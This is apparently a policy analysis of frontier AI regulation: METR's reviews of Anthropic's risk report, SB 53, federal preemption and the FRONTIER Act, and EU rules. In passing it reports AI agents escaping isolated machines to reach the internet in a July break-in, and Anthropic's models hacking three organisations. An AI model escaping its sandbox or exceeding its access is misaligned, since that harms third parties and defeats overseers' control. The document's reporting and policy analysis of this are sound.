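Auditors currently get only the access that the company offers. Goyal and colleagues point out that the three researchers who investigated OpenAI in August had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They still produced a damaging account of what happened because they could read the agents' transcripts. Written records may often be more useful to an investigator than access to the model.

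### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest example yet of a company's safety case undergoing outside review. Anthropic published it in August under its voluntary policy, not to comply with SB 53. The 186-page report covers February to July. In its section on misalignment, it uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

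ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a technical blogger's summary, notes that two of the report's four risk ratings had worsened, though neither rose above "low". These were the ratings for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised the weapons rating after disclosing an eleven-month gap in one of its filters that it had not noticed earlier. A company that wanted only to look good would have left the gap out of its report. The gap also means that Anthropic's published view of its own safety had been too favourable for months without anyone outside the company knowing.

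In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

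METR and Anthropic thus gave the same rating for different reasons. If good safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but a rating that depends on the models being weak will no longer hold as soon as they get stronger. Someone who saw only the two ratings would have thought that METR had confirmed Anthropic's argument.

The November reviews covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. In August, Anthropic had told the public that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it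 seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Its researchers suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a more comfortable impression than the private text would have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make a criticism this precise because Anthropic had committed itself to a number. Nobody could have made it about a threshold without a number, such as Google DeepMind's revised one.

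METR published a broader study on the same day. A small team had spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's test scores for released and unreleased models, its computing use and its staffing, and had interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and they ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. The factor of two is uncertain, because other reasonable analyses of the test scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

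Readers cannot judge most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

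Anthropic's reason has some merit, because a race to speed up AI research is part of the danger that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR itself thought that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Five days later, in an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold applies to either an observed or an expected speed-up, so the filing does not necessarily contradict the August report. But the company had gone from "not yet" to "met" in three months, and the evidence that would explain the change is largely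 redacted.

SB 53 did not require any of these disclosures. The threshold belongs to a voluntary policy, and faster AI research is not one of the harms the act lists. The case shows how much a capable outside reviewer can add when a company gives one access. METR corrected the reasoning behind one claim and the emphasis of another, and it told the public where evidence was missing. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered February 2026, found that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But Anthropic decided who the reviewers were, what they saw and what they could publish, and under current law it could stop inviting them.

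### Who is qualified to audit

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

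The evaluators' published disagreements with Anthropic are the best answer to the charge of bias. The objection that they lack authority is much harder to answer. Better cooperation would not resolve it, because the company can end the evaluators' access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Amodei has promised embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which would solve part of the access problem, but the company would still control that access.

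Independence is also difficult because few people understand frontier models and they move between the same few employers. By the time the study by Ziosi and colleagues came out in November, one of its writers had joined Cal OES, which receives the developers' confidential reports. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the California Report, had moved to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers, Dean Ball, had gone to OpenAI. These moves don't imply bad faith, but a strict rule against recent ties to developers would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

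Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have deep access, and at the other, many outside auditors have less access but more independence. A sensible system would probably use both, because embedded evaluators may grow too close to the company and outside auditors may miss what it hides.

California has started to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Governor Newsom recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law can create expertise quickly, but a public registry would at least let the state remove an auditor who approved whatever a client submitted.

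### State standards or better disclosure

Newsom's administration went further on 18 November with an 85-page report written in consultation with outside experts. The Governor of California announced its main proposals:

- The state, and not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- They would report more kinds of incident.
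- They would need verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

These measures would address most of the weaknesses described above. A company could not pass by setting itself an easy standard, and evaluators would no longer need an invitation. The measures would also revive, in a stronger form, much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024.

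They are still proposals. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue an executive order the following week to prepare state agencies (Wolffe, 2026, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and has backed standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority.

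A month earlier, John Bailey had argued in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that a state should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with a technology that changes this quickly. He wrote the study for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. A state writing a testing standard in 2024 would have designed it for chatbots, but by 2026 it would have needed one for hundreds of agents working together. An outdated standard can do harm if companies spend their effort on passing it and treat a pass as proof of safety.

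Supporters of stronger rules can answer that disclosure, as a starting point, has to lead to further action. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied laws on disclosing training data, not catastrophic risk, but the problem they describe applies to both. Information can be public without changing what developers do or what the public understands. Anthropic's report and METR's reviews led to a better-informed argument, but no law obliged anyone to act on it.

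Which side is right depends on what the state wants to regulate. The July break-in began when agents found a route to the internet from machines that were supposed to be isolated. Security engineers know how to test whether a machine is isolated, and an inspector could check their work. California could reasonably require isolation now, along with working monitors and a shutdown plan that the company has rehearsed. A standard for whether a model is aligned would be premature because, as Cotra argues, nobody has a reliable way to measure alignment. Until someone does, more disclosure is the better policy for alignment.

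The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would have the same problem if the state defined it by the speed of progress. METR spent eleven weeks inside one company, with unusual access, and its estimates of that speed from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. If the law set the limit at twice the earlier pace, Anthropic and the state could each use a defensible calculation and still disagree about whether the company had broken the law.

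## Whether states or the federal government should set the US rule

A developer publishes one framework and one system card for all its users, so California's disclosure law already works much like a national rule. Its opponents could ask a court to strike it down as unconstitutional or persuade Congress to displace it with federal law (preemption). As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the California, New York or Illinois act in court, and Congress has passed no preemption law. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from requiring these disclosures, but it would create federal duties that are stricter in several ways.

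### How a state rule reaches the whole country

People in any state can read the framework that California makes a company post on its website. The commitments in it can also affect customers outside California. If a company commits to testing every model for biological risk before release, customers everywhere get the tested model, because it makes little sense to test a model for Californians only. Some other state rules can be applied in one state alone. For example, a company can turn on age checks for users in one state and leave them off elsewhere.

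About a fifth of the US population lives in California, New York and Illinois. The other four-fifths benefit from the disclosures and bear any costs that companies pass on, but they did not elect the legislators who required the disclosures. This is a fair democratic objection to state rules. Whether the rules also raise a constitutional problem depends mainly on two doctrines, about interstate trade and free speech.

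### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct such commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and producers sued, saying compliance would add about $13, or 9.2%, to the cost of raising each pig. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their suit.

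States are mainly barred from favouring their own businesses over those from other states, and the producers did not claim that California had done so. They argued instead that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Court rejected that as a general rule because many ordinary state laws affect behaviour in other states.

Six justices kept an older test that lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, but they disagreed about how to apply it. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Barrett, still voted against the producers because she thought a court could not weigh money against the moral value of treating pigs better.

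SB 53 treats a company that trains a frontier model in Texas and sells access to Californians exactly as it treats a company in San Francisco. It requires the company to describe its training and testing but doesn't dictate how it trains. The pork law, by contrast, required farmers who wanted Californian customers to change their barns. SB 53's burden is also smaller. Even if the documents cost $5 million a year, that would be at most 1% of revenue for any company required to produce the full set. A challenge on these facts would probably fail.

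The requirement to submit confidential summaries of internal use is more vulnerable to legal challenge. Suppose the Texas company sells an old model in California and keeps a new prototype in-house. California's demand for a summary of the prototype's risks has no connection to any sale in the state, and the Court in *Ross* distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state. California could answer that an engineered disease or a runaway cyberattack would spread beyond Texas, and that it is requesting information, not restricting the work. If a court disagreed, it could strike down this requirement and leave the rest of the act in force.

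The commerce argument would be stronger if states made incompatible demands. If Texas banned companies from publishing biological test results that Illinois required them to publish, no company could obey both laws. At present, a company can comply with all three acts by following the strictest rule on each point.

### The limit on compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. But under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. A law that makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject usually faces strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more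 than necessary, and most laws fail this test.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that parts of a state transparency law probably violated the First Amendment. The provisions required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with each. The court reasoned that a company explaining what it counts as hate speech is taking a position in a political argument, and that the state had chosen the categories. It also held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they did more than tell customers the terms of a service. California later settled and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

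A second Ninth Circuit decision from 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may be a more damaging precedent for SB 53. It concerned a law that required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that this requirement probably compelled companies to give opinions, even though the reports were not for publication. SB 53 also requires companies to assess a risk and say how they will reduce it.

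Not everything in the disclosures is equally exposed:

- The seven basic facts in a transparency report, such as the release date and supported languages, are about as uncontroversial as a calorie count.
- A test result, such as a model completing 14 of 20 laboratory tasks, is a fact about the company's own product.
- A conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable is an opinion, and the state wrote the definition of catastrophic risk that the company has to address.

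California can reply that the danger in *NetChoice* was other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen is a technical question, not a political one, and each company chooses its own thresholds. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest. The state would have more trouble showing that publication is necessary, because a developer could argue that confidential reports would protect the public just as well. If a court agreed, the public would lose access to the disclosures, though officials would still receive reports.

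The closest legal test so far is the challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech. In March 2026 a federal trial judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. The ruling helps SB 53 a little, but it came early in the case and concerned a law that requires developers to disclose facts and hardly any opinion.

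SB 53 also gives companies less reason to sue. They can redact trade secrets, the leading developers already published similar documents, and a company that sued to avoid discussing catastrophic risk would draw attention to it. The main court fight over state AI law has been about Colorado's, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026) describes as the test case. Colorado wrote that law to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling on it might settle little about catastrophic risk reports.

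### What the White House has done

Federal attempts to stop state AI laws began in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). After members of Congress objected in a letter to reviving the idea in the annual defence bill that autumn (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025), President Trump acted without Congress.

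| Date | Federal move | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations for a federal AI law | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act | Sponsors turned its frontier AI part into a separate bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Introduced, not enacted |
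| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Signed and voluntary; first deadline is 31 December |
| 19 November 2026 | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | Bill not yet introduced |

The December 2025 order set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

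None of this displaces SB 53 by itself. A federal statute overrides conflicting state law, but a presidential order does not unless Congress has given the president that power. EPIC, a privacy group that has fought every federal preemption move since the order, argues that agencies cannot override state AI laws either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That is too broad as a general claim, since an agency can override state law on a subject Congress has told it to regulate. But no statute clearly gives the FCC authority over what AI developers publish about catastrophic risk, so an FCC standard would face a serious challenge.

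The March 2026 recommendations asked Congress to provide the missing authority to override state AI laws. CSIS describes them as a lean document calling for a light-touch national framework and preemption of both existing and future state laws.

The administration became more interested in frontier risks after it emerged in April that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software flaws by itself. CSIS reports that officials considered making developers submit their models for review before release, but the June order only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. Information shared this way may help officials, but it doesn't reach the public.

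The White House Accord is also voluntary. Companies signed it with the president on 29 September, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Hiring outside auditors would go beyond current state requirements, since California requires none and Illinois will not until 2028. But neither deadline requires companies to publish anything, and a company that missed one would not be breaking the law.

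A task force under Jay Clayton manages the administration's dealings with developers, and others are trying to influence what it asks for. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the government more information about how companies use AI to build new models. State law covers this only weakly, through the confidential summaries of internal use.

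### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and undergo outside audits. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of AI models.

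*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, preempt AB 2013, and preserve laws about how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself did not distinguish federalized laws from preempted ones. The difference would have been slight for a state official, because the state's own act would have stopped applying in either case.

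The ban was also hard to apply to laws that covered both building and using AI. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a chatbot law, a rule about how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably have survived, but a rule requiring the company to retrain the model first might not have.

The preemption quickly drew opposition. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic and 98 Republican state legislators, along with one independent, wrote to Congress on 16 June demanding that it drop the provision. In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's office says the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft.

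The bill borrows California's definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk nearly word for word, but its duties go further:

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a framework | The company decides | The company decides, above minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
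| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audit for large developers; continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for the very largest |
| Disputed redactions | No routine check | A Commerce official reviews redactions in verifiers' reports on request |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

The provision in the second row would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control. The last row matters for deterrence because a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, whereas California could collect $1 million.

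The bill counts a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. This covers a well-funded laboratory with few sales, which California's revenue test misses. But the Commerce Department could raise the computing and spending thresholds, not lower them, so it could not extend the bill to small models if they became dangerous.

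### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Section 9 of the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It also stops states from enforcing such obligations, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the three state acts as its targets. Both points would weaken any argument by California that SB 53's duties are not new because they date from January 2026. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no expiry date, so a state that disliked the result would have to persuade Congress to change it.

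The bill does not affect general laws, including those California is using in its current suit against OpenAI. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because the bill covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk. The bill also does not bar states from protecting employees who report dangers.

The bill would also leave states more room for direct safety rules than for disclosure rules. Section 9 covers disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, so it doesn't seem to reach a law ordering developers to isolate their test machines from the internet. But it would stop California from requiring an outside check that developers had complied with such a law. A court might still find that a particular safety rule conflicted with the federal scheme, but the bill would give states an odd incentive to mandate safety measures because they couldn't require companies to disclose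 what they already do about catastrophic risk.

The bill would also leave a one-year gap between the state and federal rules. Section 9 has no separate start date, so the bar on state laws would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework rule from that day, and the federal rule would not bind anyone until 1 March 2028. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but for that year they could violate them without breaking either law. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

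In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. They may prefer something different. A bipartisan group has already published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports but let states go further. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

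President Trump would still have to sign any such bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. A federal floor would impose requirements the administration dislikes and would not include the preemption of state law that it wants.

### One national rule or many state ones

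The usual argument for a national rule is that complying with different state laws is expensive. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that the FRONTIER Act would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". For disclosure about catastrophic risk, this argument is weak so far, because the three states that have acted have nearly the same laws, and the companies that must produce the full set of documents are rich. The cost could grow if 20 states wrote their own audit standards, or if California adopted the governor's November proposals and other states chose different ones. But Congress could prevent most of that increase by setting a common format and a deadline for reporting incidents, without stopping states from adding other duties.

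Expertise is a better reason for federal control. Judging whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge that no state office has. Trahan's office said the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million now. States would struggle to match that budget or to compete with the centre for the few people who can do the work. This supports a strong federal regulator, but it doesn't show that states should stop asking developers their own questions.

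CSIS argues for letting states experiment. States have tried several versions of frontier AI law, and Congress can copy what worked. The FRONTIER Act supports this argument, because its sponsors took most of its structure from California, and Illinois already requires the outside audits they propose. But the effects of a state's law are hard to measure. A company that hires an auditor for Illinois will have the same model audited for everyone, so nobody can compare audited companies in Illinois with unaudited ones in Ohio. Researchers can only compare the same companies before and after a law, while the technology is also changing.

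States are also a safeguard if the federal government sets a weak rule or doesn't enforce a strong one. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues that a weak federal standard can work as a moratorium if it blocks stricter state laws. This is largely what happened with US tobacco regulation after 1966. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this concern by letting state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duties. Under the bill's verification rules, however, a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violation. An administration friendly to a company could file first, settle for little and perhaps end the state's case too.

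On balance, a federal floor seems better than either the present arrangement or the FRONTIER Act as written. It would apply the main duties nationwide, under a law passed by a legislature the whole country elects, and bring in federal expertise. It would also let states act if the federal government did not. If Congress will pass a federal law only if it preempts state laws, the FRONTIER Act's duties are strong enough to make accepting preemption worth considering, provided that the ban on state laws expires after a few years, as the one in the June draft would have.

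### What would remain without either

Congress could also block the state laws without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Companies could then stop publishing frameworks, or break them without facing a fine under SB 53. No state would receive incident reports or summaries of internal use, and Illinois's audits would not begin.

Some disclosure would continue under the moratorium. Developers published system cards before any law required them, and the Accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about important risks to the business, which is why Anthropic disclosed in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Federal officials could still sue a company for deceiving its customers, and so could state officials unless the moratorium was broad enough to block their cases. European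 law would still require documents from companies that sell in Europe.

These sources work best for companies that want to be seen as careful and for dangers that could cost investors money. OpenAI chose to tell the public about the July break-in, and probably would have done so without a state law, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach. The public would be most likely to lose information about incidents that no outsider had noticed, at companies that saw no advantage in disclosing them.

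## What the European Union and Asian countries already require

Under European Union (EU) rules, the largest US developers already give regulators a much fuller account of a new model's safety than California requires, but the EU's publication requirement is weaker than California's. South Korea requires a report to a ministry, Japan relies on voluntary answers to a questionnaire, and China reviews chatbots mainly for the content of their output. None of these three countries requires developers to publish their assessments of a new model's catastrophic risks.

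### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which are roughly what US states call foundation models. Most of its safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, basic rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Of the four example training runs worked out earlier, only one exceeds California's threshold, but all four exceed the EU's.

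A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test scores and number of users. It could designate a distilled model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 operations, which California's law would not cover.

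The EU has no revenue test, so a start-up with almost no sales has the same basic duties as Google, though it may write less detailed reports. The independent experts who drafted the detailed safety rules assumed they would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it or give companies a quick way to contest it. The problem is more pressing in the EU than in California, because the EU's threshold is lower and its duties are heavier.

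### What the AI Office receives

CSIS counts four extra duties under the act for models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure. The act gives little detail on how to comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the act's requirements. Its safety chapter calls for two documents much like California's, a framework and a "Model Report".

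The framework must set out tiers of risk and the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. California does not require this forecast. The company must send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of approving it. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. At least once a year, the company must check whether it has followed its framework and record any failures. The Code does not require companies to send this record to the AI Office, but the office can request it.

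The Model Report differs most from what California requires. It must include:

- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
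- how it has used the model, including to develop or check other models
- how it intends to develop the model over the next six months
- available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason why none took part.

Random samples make it harder for a company to show officials only its best examples. The company also has to explain in its Model Report what would make its safety argument fail, which could be even more useful. METR, for example, thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited. A Model Report should reveal that kind of dependence.

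A company may redact the Model Report only if a national security law that applies to it requires this. It cannot withhold trade secrets from the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. The company does not need the office's approval before launch, so officials may still be reading the report after the model is in use.

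The Code is stricter than California about changes. A company must update its report before it markets a deliberate change that materially undermines its safety argument. New tools, more computing power when the model answers questions, and new uses can all undermine that argument. The always-on agents that OpenAI built on GPT-6 Astra would probably require an updated report, even if the model itself had not changed. For its most capable models, a company must generally send an updated report every six months.

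Outside evaluation was one of the most disputed parts of the Code. According to CSIS, companies objected that requiring it went beyond the act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The final version requires outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

### What the public can read

The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. California has no such exceptions, so it gives the public a firmer right to a document, although that document may be very short.

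The act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The summary may interest authors whose work the provider used, but readers can learn little from it about whether the model is dangerous.

There is a good case for giving a regulator the full evidence, because companies can be more candid when rivals and attackers will not read it, and officials can ask follow-up questions. But this depends on having enough officials who can understand the evidence. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the safety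 unit alone. METR needed a small team and eleven weeks to study one question at one company, so the AI Office's safety team will have to choose carefully what to examine.

Public summaries can also leave outsiders unsure whether a company has met its EU duties. OpenAI's public framework, for example, sets no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the EU's rules cover and California's law does not. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail, but readers of the public version cannot tell whether it did.

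### Who has signed, and why

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must show compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal to sign shows that a large company can resist this pressure.

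If a company signs the Code and then fails to follow it, that failure is evidence that the company breached the EU's act, but is not in itself a breach. The Commission would still have to show that the company had breached the act. In California, by contrast, a large developer breaks the law by violating its own framework. Following the Code is also not conclusive proof of compliance with the act, according to the Code's own text.

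### Deadlines, fines and the first enforcement

Under the Code, a company's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
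| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days. CSIS says that companies have longer to report in the EU than under most US bills. For a death, this is true of New York, where the usual deadline is 72 hours, but not of California, where it is 15 days. The EU's two-day deadline is shorter than both. The EU also covers many more incidents. For example, if model weights were stolen but nobody was injured, the company would have to report the theft in the EU but not in California.

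The act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California could collect at most $1 million per violation.

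A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus left these powers intact but postponed the act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate group of products. One change does affect frontier developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can therefore examine a chatbot and the model behind it together, instead of leaving the chatbot to national authorities. Digital Policy Alert dates the change to 2 August 2026, the same day as the enforcement powers.

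The AI Office quickly began using its powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) connects these requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to the three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked. It adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

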